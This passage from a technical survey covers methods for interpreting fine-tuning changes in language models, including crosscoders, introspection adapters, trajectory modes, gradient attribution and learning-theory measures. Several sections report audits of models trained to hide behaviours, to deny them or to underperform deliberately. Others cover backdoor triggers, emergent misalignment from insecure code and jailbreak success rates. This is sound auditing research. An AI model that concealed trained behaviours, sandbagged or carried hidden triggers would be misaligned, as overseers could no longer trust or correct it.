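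Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the trace substantially, even at one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents. With equal amounts of each, no investigator averaged a score above 2. Llama 3.2 1B lost its trace most quickly, but it also learned the false facts less well. This trade-off was much smaller in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B.

So a model can keep much of what it learned while most of the trace disappears, and fine-tuning may have changed something important even when no trace is found. The removal test measured only how well the models predicted the fine-tuning documents, not whether they stopped stating the false facts.

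The shift is more than a by-product, however. The number sequences contained no cats, so in that model δ revealed the acquired preference rather than the visible subject of the data. Gröger and colleagues also found that a constant shift could produce most of what an adapter had learned. An activation difference is best read as a clue to the subject, and further tests can then connect it to a behaviour.

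Interpreting activation differences can be automated. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) turns them into sentences instead of lists of words. In models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, the sentences named the word in most cases. The paper recommends comparing such sentences with controls.

### Crosscoders: one dictionary for two models

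An average vector mixes everything that changed. A crosscoder tries to separate the change into concepts. It extends the sparse autoencoder to two models by learning one dictionary for both. Each entry j has an activation fⱼ(x), which the models share, and two directions, bⱼ for the original model and cⱼ for the fine-tuned one:

h_base(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) bⱼ + constant
h_ft(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) cⱼ + constant

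If bⱼ has length zero and cⱼ doesn't, the entry seems to represent a concept that only the fine-tuned model has. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this inference often fails. The original crosscoder keeps its entries sparse with the penalty

λ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) (‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

which can make a shared concept look new in two ways.

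**Complete shrinkage** affects concepts that are weaker in the original model. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 2 to the fine-tuned activation and 0.4 to the original one, with fⱼ = 1 and λ = 1. For a contribution of length a, training the crosscoder minimizes (a − r)² + r over the learned length r, which gives r = a − 0.5, or zero if a is below 0.5. The fine-tuned direction therefore has length 1.5 and the original one has length 0, although the concept is present in both models.

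**Latent decoupling** splits one concept into separate entries. If a concept has length 1 in both models, a single shared entry adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Separate entries for the original and fine-tuned models also add 2 in total, so the penalty does not favor the shared entry. Minder and colleagues found pairs of such entries that pointed in exactly the same direction.

They proposed a test called latent scaling. For each supposedly new entry, the test finds the multiple β of fⱼ(x)cⱼ that best fits the original model's activations, then divides β by the best multiple for the fine-tuned model. A ratio near zero supports the claim that the concept is new, and a ratio near one means that both models contain it equally. The same calculation detects shrinkage when applied to the part of the original activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and decoupling when applied to the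 reconstructed part.

Their correction replaces the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest entry activations in each batch. A shared entry then uses one of these places, while a split concept uses two. Also, no penalty pushes short directions to zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) instead penalizes the joint length of the two directions. In the example above, the penalty would be √2 (about 1.41) for a shared entry and 2 for separate entries. An experiment with this penalty found no exclusive entries, but that doesn't prove there were none, because the penalty favors sharing.

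Minder and colleagues compared the two training methods on Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. The original penalty produced 3,176 entries that appeared only in the chat model, and most failed the latent scaling test. Most of the apparently new entries from BatchTopK passed. They responded to inputs such as harmful requests, questions about the model's own feelings, and false statements by the user.

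To see whether the entries affected behaviour, the researchers added their contributions to the original model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. They took the same number of BatchTopK entries, 3,176, and split them in half by how exclusive they looked. Over the first nine response tokens they measured, the half that looked more exclusive reduced the divergence by 50%, and the other half reduced it by 6%. With the original penalty, entries that looked more exclusive did not reduce it more than the others, although latent scaling could still identify the important ones.

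Even with the correction, the dictionary misses much of the change. Using all the entries reduced the divergence by 78% over those early tokens but by only 59% over full responses, where the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information as the part it reconstructed. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now uses in different contexts, because both models share fⱼ.

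### A crosscoder for small changes

Chat training changes a great deal, but narrow fine-tuning may change only a few concepts. Those concepts contribute little to the total reconstruction error, so an ordinary crosscoder spends its limited places on what both models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by adding a loss for the difference itself:

‖(h_ft − h_base) − Σⱼ fⱼ (cⱼ − bⱼ)‖²

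The sum leaves out the 20% of entries that they reserve for shared concepts, so only the other entries can explain the difference. To make the difference easier to see, they also take 200,000 general prompts, answer half with the original model and half with the fine-tuned one, and run both models on all of these texts. Building this dataset does not require knowing the fine-tuned behaviour.

They tested ten fine-tuned models with false facts, a secret word, a preference for cats or harmful advice. For each model, they examined the three entries whose directions were most exclusive to it. They counted a success if changing an entry altered the behaviour and the examples that activated that entry most strongly made sense. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with reserved shared entries on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five.

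In the clearest cases, the entries also worked on the original model. It normally rejected the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but endorsed it when the researchers added the relevant direction. The results were weaker for the model that preferred cats. Adding the direction had inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and it made the original model more likely to talk about animals in general. The section "Emergent misalignment as a test of both kinds of account" returns to the directions found in models trained on harmful advice.

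When a grader had to infer the purpose of fine-tuning from the entries, Delta-Crosscoder scored about as well as the Activation Difference Lens on false facts and harmful advice. Both scored perfectly on the secret word, and the Activation Difference Lens did better on the preference for cats. Kassem and colleagues included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training texts by default. If the strongest examples came from those data, the grader saw part of the answer. They report that leaving the data out didn't change the results qualitatively.

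They also claim a false-positive rate of zero across the ten models, but they counted misses, where the method failed to find a real change, instead of false positives. A comparison of two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B was a better test of false positives. The original model's share of each entry's total length, ‖bⱼ‖ / (‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖), stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so no entry looked exclusive. This test is still easy, because identical models have identical activations on every text, and it doesn't show what the method would find in a model with harmless fine-tuning.

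### Training a model to describe its own change

Both activation methods leave someone to interpret words or examples. Goel and colleagues had the fine-tuned model give the interpretation. In their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, they first create many fine-tuned versions Mᵢ of one original model, each with a known change yᵢ. They then train a single adapter A that works with all of them, using the loss

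L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ + A)

where q is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" At test time, they attach the same adapter to a fine-tuned model that it has never been trained with. The adapter and the question are the same for every test model, so a correct answer about a new topic has to draw on that model's weight difference.

The first test used the hidden-topic models described earlier, which mention a topic only after a code. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 of them, trained the adapter on 4,660 and tested it on the other 100. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the adapter averaged 4.76, while asking the model directly scored 1.21 and guessing from 20 ordinary conversations scored 1.38. The score stayed above 4.5 when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger. An adapter trained only on rank-1 weight differences also worked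 on higher-rank ones, but less well on those from full fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B.

For the second test, each model learned 100 invented news stories that expanded on one headline, without seeing the headline itself, and the adapter had to state the headline. This is an easier test of hidden knowledge, because the model would write a story about the event when asked for a story. The adapter still did better than a summary of such a story, which tended to include details that weren't in the headline.

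The method broke down when the kind of change was new.

| Adapter trained on | Qwen3-4B, hidden topics | Qwen3-4B, news | Gemma3-4B, hidden topics | Gemma3-4B, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| News stories | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| No adapter, direct question | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

It also failed to report triggers. After training specifically on the three-digit codes, the adapters named none of the 100 test codes correctly in any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that recognizing a code may be much easier than producing it, just as a program can check a password without containing it in readable form.

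### More models, more kinds of change

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute the poor transfer mainly to small models and uniform training data. They switched to Llama 3.3 70B, used hundreds of fine-tuned models with several kinds of behavior, and added a DPO stage that favored accurate reports over invented ones.

They tested the result on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have concerning behaviours and not to admit them. An automated investigator with the adapter and ten guesses per model made at least one correct guess 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Training on more categories of behaviour helped less on AuditBench than on new behaviours from the training categories. With Qwen3-14B, going from one category to seven raised the rate of correct reports on those new behaviours from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate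 reached 10% with five categories and then levelled off.

The main weakness is that a model with none of the behaviours from the adapter's training tends to report some of them anyway, especially if it is the original model without fine-tuning. Two models trained to underperform deliberately reported some form of deliberate underperformance in 33% of their answers, but comparable models without that behaviour also did so in 16% of theirs, so a single report is weak evidence.

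We don't yet know whether such adapters read weights or activations. Shenoy and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter in one layer achieved 69% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter in all layers, and that even a constant vector helped. This suggests that much of the information is already in the fine-tuned model's activations and that the adapter mainly prompts the model to report it.

### Requirements and checks

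All three approaches need access to the weights, because they read or alter activations, but they don't analyze the individual entries.

| | Activation Difference Lens | Crosscoder | Description adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models compared | Original and fine-tuned | Original and fine-tuned | Fine-tuned only, once the adapter exists |
| Preparation | 10,000 ordinary texts | A new dictionary, trained on about 200 million tokens for Delta-Crosscoder | Hundreds or thousands of fine-tuned models with known changes |
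| Result | Words and altered answers | Separate concepts with example texts | A sentence |
| Direct check | Add or remove the vector | Latent scaling, then add or remove the entry | Test the behaviour that the sentence describes |

The labelled models are the most demanding requirement. *WaXup* (2026) proposes averaging the weights of existing fine-tuned models to create more training examples. The effort is easier to justify for a developer who has to check many versions of the same original model, because one adapter works for all of them.

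Adding or removing a direction shows that it can affect the output, but not that fine-tuning created the behaviour through it. A useful control for testing this is a model fine-tuned on the same prompts with ordinary answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one for each backdoor and found that two apparent detections also occurred in the controls, so the methods had detected the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. An outside auditor usually can't build such a control without the training data, so researchers have to measure these false detections on known cases first.

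A description is easier to understand than the other results, but it can be the hardest to verify. If an adapter produces a description saying that a model promotes basketball, but the model never mentions basketball in ordinary conversation, the description may be false, or the behaviour may depend on a trigger that the adapter cannot identify. Finding words about basketball in the activation or weight difference would make the description more credible. Not finding them in the activations would be only weak evidence against it, because a well-hidden behaviour may leave no trace there until the trigger appears.

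## Following the update through the whole training run

The path that training took matters for working out how much each part of the weight change contributed, even though the final weights alone determine the model's outputs. This is because the effect of changing one weight often depends on the values of the other weights at the time.

### How the order of changes affects the credit

If a model's output is the product of two weights, f = ab, and training moves (a, b) from (1, 1) to (2, 3), the output rises by 5, from 1 to 6. If a moves first, it adds 1 to the output and b then adds 4. If b moves first, it adds 2 and a then adds 3.

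| Path from (1, 1) to (2, 3) | Credit to a | Credit to b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a moves first | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| b moves first | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Both move together in a straight line | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| a rises to 5, b rises to 3, a falls to 2 | −5 | 10 | 5 |
| Expansion at the starting point | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the fourth row, a has negative credit even though it ends higher than it started, because it rose while b was small and fell while b was large. The last row uses the derivatives at (1, 1) throughout, so its total leaves out 2, the product of the changes in a and b. In a near-linear run the derivatives hardly change, so every row would give about the same answer.

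The straight-line row needs only the original and final weights, so a static account can include it. Integrating the derivatives along that line gives credits that add up to the exact total even in a nonlinear model, but training probably followed a different path. Credit also differs from the effect of removing a change. Undoing the change in *a* lowers the final output by 3, and undoing the change in *b* lowers it by 4. These effects sum to 7, more than the total change of 5.

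### Trajectory modes and their effects

Mode Dynamics, Honarvar's method, divides the credit along the path that training actually took, as far as saved checkpoints record it.

1. Subtract each checkpoint from the next one. Treat each difference vₜ as one long vector that covers all the weights, and put these vectors side by side in a matrix.
2. Apply singular value decomposition to that matrix. This gives a set of orthogonal directions uₖ in weight space, the trajectory modes. Every recorded update is a weighted sum of them, vₜ = Σₖ cₖₜ uₖ, where cₖₜ is the distance moved along mode k during update t.
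3. Calculate the effect of each movement on the output, cₖₜ J(x, θₜ) uₖ, using the derivatives J at the weights that the model had at the time.
4. Add up each mode's effects over the run, and rank the modes by the size of the total.

WeightWatch applies the same decomposition to the ΔW of a single matrix. Here the decomposition splits a sequence of updates, so one mode can span every layer, and the mode's coefficients show when the model moved along it.

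To test whether the path matters, Honarvar repeats the calculation with all the effects fixed at their values for θ₀. With every mode included, this version equals J(x, θ₀)(θₙ − θ₀), the first-order expansion from the near-linear regime.

The largest test used 51 public checkpoints of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, from the start of pretraining to step 143,000. Honarvar ranked the 50 modes on one set of texts, then measured how well they reproduced the total change in logits on another set. The top 20 modes gave an R² of 0.967, and all 50 gave 0.9998. The frozen version had an R² of −0.018, about as bad as predicting no change. The five modes with the largest effects gave an R² of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the five with the most movement.

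A reconstruction with a high R² can still be useless. The 20-mode version did not have the same most probable token as the trained model on any of the 128 test texts. R² measures errors across all 50,304 logits, but the most probable token depends only on which logit is highest. With 101 checkpoints and 80 of the resulting 100 modes, the reconstruction matched the trained model's most probable token on 64% of the texts.

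The modes also depend on the spacing between checkpoints. In a small transformer, Honarvar compared modes from checkpoints 1,000 steps apart with those from checkpoints 100 steps apart. The number of important modes changed little, but the average overlap between the five leading directions was only 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the Pythia checkpoints were 3,000 or 4,000 steps apart, so each "update" summed thousands of steps, and any back-and-forth movement within it had already cancelled out.

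### Small tasks and blocked directions

Honarvar also trained 675 small transformers on three tasks: copying a token, recalling which token had followed an earlier occurrence of a marker, and memorizing random labels. All reached perfect training accuracy. He measured the effective number of modes with the participation ratio, which is one divided by the sum of the modes' squared shares. It equals m when m modes contribute equally. The average ratio was 3.8 for copying, 11.0 for recall and 13.0 for random labels.

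A similar count for the change in the output matrix, which requires only the initial and final weights, was about the same for all three tasks. Following the path therefore revealed a difference that did not appear in this static count. The comparison is uneven, though, because the static count covered one matrix and the path count covered the whole network.

In the blocking experiment on the recall task, described in the first section, he completed a normal run to find its modes, then restarted from the same initial weights and removed selected directions from every gradient. The table shows accuracy on unseen sequences after 7,000 steps, when normal training reached 95.7%.

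| Directions blocked | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modes with the largest effects on the output | 29.8% | 21.5% | 38.6% |
| Modes with similar movement but smaller effects | 89.1% | 86.1% | 87.0% |
| The leading modes, shuffled within each weight matrix | 95.7% | 96.0% | 95.8% |

The controls make this good evidence that the leading directions matter for learning the task. But blocking five directions did less damage than blocking three, so the damage doesn't simply grow with the number blocked. Training stopped at step 10,000, when accuracy in the affected runs was still between 35% and 48%, and these models might have recovered with more training. The directions came from a finished run, so the experiment doesn't show that one could have identified them in advance.

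The work is a single-author preprint, and it tests models trained from scratch, not fine-tuned ones. Training from scratch especially affects the frozen comparison, because Pythia's starting weights were random and an expansion around them approximates 143,000 steps of pretraining poorly. An expansion around a pretrained model could be much more accurate over a short fine-tuning run.

### Separating signal from noise in the updates

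Each training step depends partly on which examples were in the batch. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) tries to separate this noise from movement that persists over several updates. The method takes a rolling window of consecutive checkpoint differences (ten, for example), computes their singular values, and divides each by the next. The largest ratio marks the "spectral edge". For singular values of 10, 6, 2, 1.9 and 1.8, the ratios are 1.7, 3.0, 1.05 and 1.06. The second ratio is the largest, so the first two directions count as signal and the rest as noise.

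In four runs of a 51-million-parameter model trained on short stories, the edge came after the second direction. The ratio at the edge rose during rapid learning, stayed high for a while, and collapsed around step 7,500, when the loss was levelling off.

In the other experiment, Xu pretrained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on one collection of web text and then fine-tuned it on another. The ratio between the third and fourth singular values changed sharply within 200 to 400 steps of the switch. However, the learning-rate schedule changed at the same point, so the new data may not have been the only cause. Both datasets were also general web text, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the method would detect a narrow new behaviour.

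The choice of that ratio is also a weakness. Xu reports three signal directions for GPT-2 because the third ratio followed the validation loss most closely, but the rule of taking the largest ratio gives one or two.

The directions labeled "noise" were far more uneven than independent random noise would be, which Xu attributes to Adam's rescaling. A rare kind of training example could also move the weights weakly and irregularly, and this method would count its effect as noise.

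### From weight changes to training examples

Neither method identifies the examples behind a change. Gradient-based data attribution does this by comparing the gradient of a training example z with the gradient of the output x to be explained. If their inner product is positive, a small step on z makes x more likely. Since ∇L equals JᵀG, this inner product is

∇L(x)·∇L(z) = G(x)ᵀ K(x, z) G(z)

which is the tangent kernel between the two texts, weighted by the gap between prediction and target on each.

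TracIn, a well-known version, adds up these inner products at checkpoints along the run, each multiplied by the learning rate. It gives a dynamical account of the particular run. Influence functions instead ask how the final solution would shift if z counted slightly more in the training loss, and they use

∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at the final weights. The correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose the loss curves 100 times as strongly in the first of two weights as in the second, so that H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and the gradient for x is (1, 1). An example with gradient (2, 0) has an inner product of 2, and one with gradient (0, 1) has an inner product of 1. After the correction, the values are 0.02 and 1.

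For a large model, the main obstacle is the computation and memory required, because each example's gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of outer products of input vectors and error signals. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compress it by projecting these vectors to 32 dimensions each and keeping only the strongest outer product of the result, which leaves 64 numbers per matrix. They also use only the last four layers and omit the curvature correction, because they need a ranking rather than an exact effect. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight GPUs.

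### Comparing the gradients of harmful answers and training examples

Reddy and colleagues used this method to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code also gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They collected harmful answers from two such models, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the other on Mistral-Small-24B. They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code examples by how similar their gradients were to those of the harmful answers.

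The table shows how often a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one. Chance is 0.5.

| Model used for the gradients | Source of the harmful answers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

The Mistral result is striking because the code and the harmful answers have little in common on the surface. Qwen's own result is much weaker. Qwen's score of 0.247 on Mistral's answers is more than a failure to transfer, because it means secure code had the higher similarity about three times out of four.

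The difference between the last two columns matters most for explaining the training dynamics. Gradients at the final weights describe what the next step on an example would do, but the steps that made the model misaligned happened at earlier weights. At the original weights, the method barely separated the two kinds of code. The link between insecure code and harmful answers may have developed during fine-tuning, in which case the tangent kernel must have changed considerably for these texts.

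The score may also partly reflect which examples the model has already seen. The fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, and training on an example changes its gradient by shrinking the gap. Insecure code that the model had never seen would be a useful control, and gradients from checkpoints during fine-tuning would show when the link appeared. The experiment shows a correlation in the finished models but doesn't trace the behaviour through training.

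In a second experiment, which included retraining, Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of examples in Tulu 3, a large public fine-tuning dataset, whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers from another dataset. They then fine-tuned three small models and attacked each by adding optimized strings of text to harmful requests. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | All data | 20% removed by a language model judge | 20% removed by gradient |
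|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Removing more did not always help. With 40% of the data gone, the success rate for Llama went back up to 39%.

The gradients came from a separate model that had not trained on Tulu 3, so the filter doesn't trace any particular run. It is also hard to say what the filter selects, because it removed about 40% of the examples from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two collections of safety training data, and one of the removed examples was a plain refusal of a harmful request. The retraining results support gradient similarity as a practical filter, but not the idea that each removed example had pushed the models towards unsafe answers.

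### The landscape around a solution

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, describes learning through the shape of the loss around a solution. Its central measure is the local learning coefficient, λ. Let vol(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at the solution. Then

λ = −lim log₂ [vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)] as ε approaches 0

so halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ). Suppose the model f = ab has to output 6 and its loss is the squared error. The weights (2, 3) are a perfect solution, but so are all others on the curve ab = 6. The weights with a loss below ε form a strip around that curve, and its width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss fixed both weights, the region would shrink in two directions and λ would be 1. In simple cases like these, λ is half the number of directions in which the data constrain the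 weights.

The coefficient λ matters because Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every weight setting given the data, favours solutions with a low λ. If two solutions have the same loss on n examples, the odds in favour of the one with the lower λ grow roughly as n raised to the difference between their coefficients. For a difference of 0.5 and 10,000 examples, the odds are about 100 to 1. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) acknowledge that extending this result to gradient descent is a hypothesis.

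A susceptibility measures how the loss landscape around one component of the model, such as an attention head, responds to a change in the training data. Researchers sample many weight settings near the trained ones. For each setting, they record the increase in overall loss from varying the component and the loss on one token in its context. The susceptibility is the negative of the covariance between these two quantities. The sign is negative because giving the token more weight in the data makes settings that predict it badly less probable, which lowers the average of any quantity that tends to be high at those settings.

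Susceptibilities for many components and tokens form a matrix χ. A small change dh in the data mix changes the structural measurements μ by

dμ = χ dh

Wang and Murfet invert this relation with the pseudoinverse, dh = χ⁺ dμ, to find data that would produce a desired change, an approach they call patterning. The calculation is still first-order, but it predicts changes in internal structure rather than in a particular answer.

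### Choosing data to shape what a model learns

Wang and Murfet first tried this on the induction circuit of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters. This circuit is a group of attention heads that continues a repeated sequence by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what followed it. Susceptibilities identified the relevant tokens, most of which were in repeated phrases. Removing these tokens from the loss almost completely prevented the circuit from forming, and counting them two or four times made it form sooner. Both effects are expected because the circuit helps predict repeated phrases, but the calculation found the right tokens without hand-written rules.

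In the other, more revealing experiment, transformers learned to judge whether brackets were correctly nested, but the training data left out every incorrectly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore reach perfect accuracy on the training data by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. Its accuracy on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned.

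Wang and Murfet designed two additions to the data, each meant to raise λ for one rule and so favour the other. Both rules classify the added sequences identically. Wang and Murfet trained 100 models on each version of the data.

| Training data | Intended effect | Average accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 31.0% |
| With "almost nested" sequences | Favour counting | 0.4% |
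| With "almost equal" sequences | Favour nesting | 49.7% |

Both additions moved the results in the predicted direction, but only one worked for the predicted reason. The "almost nested" sequences raised λ for the nesting rule and left it nearly unchanged for counting, as intended. The "almost equal" sequences were meant to raise λ for counting, but they lowered it for both rules, and much more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for the first-order calculation. If they had looked only at the behaviour, the second experiment would have seemed to confirm an explanation that was wrong in its details.

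### Transitions identified after the fact

Researchers have also plotted λ over training and matched its rises and plateaus to stages of learning. A common objection is that they do the matching after the fact. A training run contains many events, so a curve with several bends will probably line up with some of them.

Xu's results depend heavily on choices made in the analysis. During the collapse phase of the story model, the correlation between the ratio and the loss averaged 0.64, 0.86 or 0.94, depending on how the start and end of the phase were marked. Changes in the loss came before changes in the ratio with a window of ten updates, but after them with longer windows. Xu also reports that a similar measure gives warning of sudden improvements in generalization 600 to 1,700 steps ahead. A convincing test of that claim would fix the window and the alarm threshold before new runs begin.

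Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) make a more careful comparison in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They first removed or altered components of Pythia-1B to find the ones that match brackets, without using the landscape. They then measured the landscape of all 144 attention heads and MLPs at 154 checkpoints. One measure was the Fisher trace, which shows how quickly the predictions change when a component's weights move in random directions.

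Changes in a component's Fisher trace followed changes in how much its removal mattered, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Replacing the component's own removal effect with the median for the whole model only lowered the correlation to 0.50. Most of the agreement therefore reflects a trend shared across the model and wouldn't help locate a newly formed mechanism. Another landscape measure, taken at the final checkpoint, had a correlation of 0.64 with components' removal effects on artificial bracket strings, but only 0.16 on brackets in ordinary text.

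Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the standard way to estimate λ. The method samples random weights near the solution, but in Pythia-1B the sampling moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the solution's immediate surroundings. When the researchers kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate. The estimate also kept growing as they made the measurement more sensitive, so it did not give a single number of constrained directions.

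Patterning is less open to the objection, because Wang and Murfet chose the data before training and predicted which way the results would move. Blocking directions during training is also an intervention, although Honarvar had to complete one run before choosing which directions to block in the next.

### Recording a fine-tuning run

These methods have had limited use in fine-tuning so far. Besides the web-text experiment and the two gradient studies, Ji and colleagues cite work that applies susceptibility methods to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers to help train another model.

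Fine-tuning with adapters would be a practical setting for Mode Dynamics because the checkpoints are small. At four bytes per number, 101 checkpoints take up about 2.8 terabytes for a full 7-billion-parameter model and about 4 gigabytes for an adapter with 10 million parameters. However, the modes depend on how one writes down the weights, so different pairs of A and B can give the same adapter but different modes. Calculating the modes from successive changes in the product BA avoids this problem.

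Such a recording could show whether explaining a particular run requires a dynamical account. One would calculate each mode's contribution twice on texts where the new behaviour appears, once along the training path and once with the mode's effect frozen at the original weights. If the two results agree for each mode, the order of the steps has little influence on the credit each mode receives, and someone with only the original and final weights could assign nearly the same credit to each direction. Large differences would identify the directions whose effects changed during training, and the checkpoints would show when they changed.

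## Why training methods leave different patterns in the weights

A developer who saved no checkpoints can still examine the finished weights, which often contain clear patterns. Reinforcement learning leaves most of the stored weights unchanged. Adapters add strong new directions to weight matrices. Most fine-tuning changes activations more in late layers than in early ones. These patterns could come from what the model learned, or from the optimizer, the learning rate, the number format or the shape of the adapter.

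### Most weights stay the same after reinforcement learning

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of public models before and after fine-tuning, treating a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. Supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning usually left more than two thirds unchanged. They count DPO and other preference methods (KTO, SimPO and ORPO) as reinforcement learning, along with PPO, PRIME and GRPO, which train on the model's own attempts.

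The table shows how the share of unchanged weights depends on the tolerance.

| Method | Model | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | 81% | 76% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | 95% | 88% |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | 96% | 72% |
| SimPO | Llama 3 8B | 87% | 79% |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B (beta) | 77% | 73% |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B (alpha) | 53% | 50% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 69% | 68% |
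| PPO | Math-Shepherd 7B | 81% | 52% |
| PRIME | Eurus-2 7B | 77% | 75% |

Mukherjee and colleagues report that about 5% to 30% of the weights changed, but with the smaller tolerance, about half changed in two of these models.

The changed weights were spread throughout the network, making up a similar share of nearly every matrix. The layer normalization weights, which rescale activations, hardly changed. In the four models where the researchers measured the rank of the weight differences, it averaged more than 99% of the maximum possible.

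Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether training only the changed weights is enough. They repeated a DPO run and a PRIME run from the same starting weights, but froze every weight that the original run had left unchanged. The new models scored slightly higher on average than the original ones (41.9% against 40.3% for DPO, and 72.2% against 69.8% for PRIME). Their weights matched those of the original models in 94.0% of positions for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME.

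The frozen weights inflate this agreement because they agree automatically. If the PRIME run froze 77% of the weights, the unchanged share in the public PRIME model, then only about 59% of the trained weights agreed. All the weights agreed within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, but at the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, Adam would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move a weight that far.

The weight difference also leaves out weights that changed during training but returned to their original value. Across the checkpoints of a PRIME run, 72% of the weights never changed, 20% ended with a new value, and about 8% changed and then returned. More than a quarter of the weights that changed are therefore missing from the final difference. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a similar figure, 8.5%, as a share of the weights that ever changed, but it fits their breakdown only as a share of all weights.

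### Supervised fine-tuning can be sparse too

Sparse updates don't require reinforcement learning. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers with the ordinary supervised loss left 91% of its weights unchanged. A method that repeats this sampling and training several times left 69% unchanged. DPO left only 7% to 8% unchanged in a Zephyr model that had not first been trained on similar data.

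Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that updates are sparse mainly when the training data resemble what the model would write anyway. Removing GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model barely reduced the share of unchanged weights, from 69.8% to 68.8%.

They suggest that familiar data require little change because the model already gives them a high probability. The per-step formula supports this for plain gradient descent, since the gap between prediction and target is small. With Adam, however, a small gradient that keeps the same sign can move a weight about as far as a large one. The comparison also relies partly on public models whose training settings differ and are not always known. One of those settings, the learning rate, strongly affects sparsity.

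### Changes too small to store

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the sparsity is partly an effect of how computers store weights. Developers commonly use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number, from about 0.000008 near 0.001 to about 0.00012 near 0.02.

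Suppose training moves every weight by 10⁻⁶ per step in a constant direction, and the software keeps a more precise working copy of the weights. A weight of 0.001 moves half the gap between adjacent stored values in about four steps, so its stored value changes. A weight of 0.02 needs about 61 steps. After 20 steps, both weights have moved equally far, but only the smaller one appears to have changed. A fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ would miss the first change in its stored value, because the gap near 0.001 is smaller than the tolerance.

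Zhu and colleagues therefore used a tolerance proportional to the size of the weight. By this measure, supervised fine-tuning left between 0.6% and 19% of the weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards left between 36% and 92%. The lowest reinforcement learning values, below 40%, came from long runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Raising the learning rate removed most of this sparsity in the updates. They also cite work in which storing the weights in a 32-bit format removed most of it without improving performance.

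If a model performs well in bfloat16, the weight changes visible in that format are enough to produce its behaviour. Changes too small to appear in bfloat16 still matter for explaining how the model learned, because the training examples that produced them also influenced the weights, and counting changed weights misses that influence.

### Why the same positions keep changing

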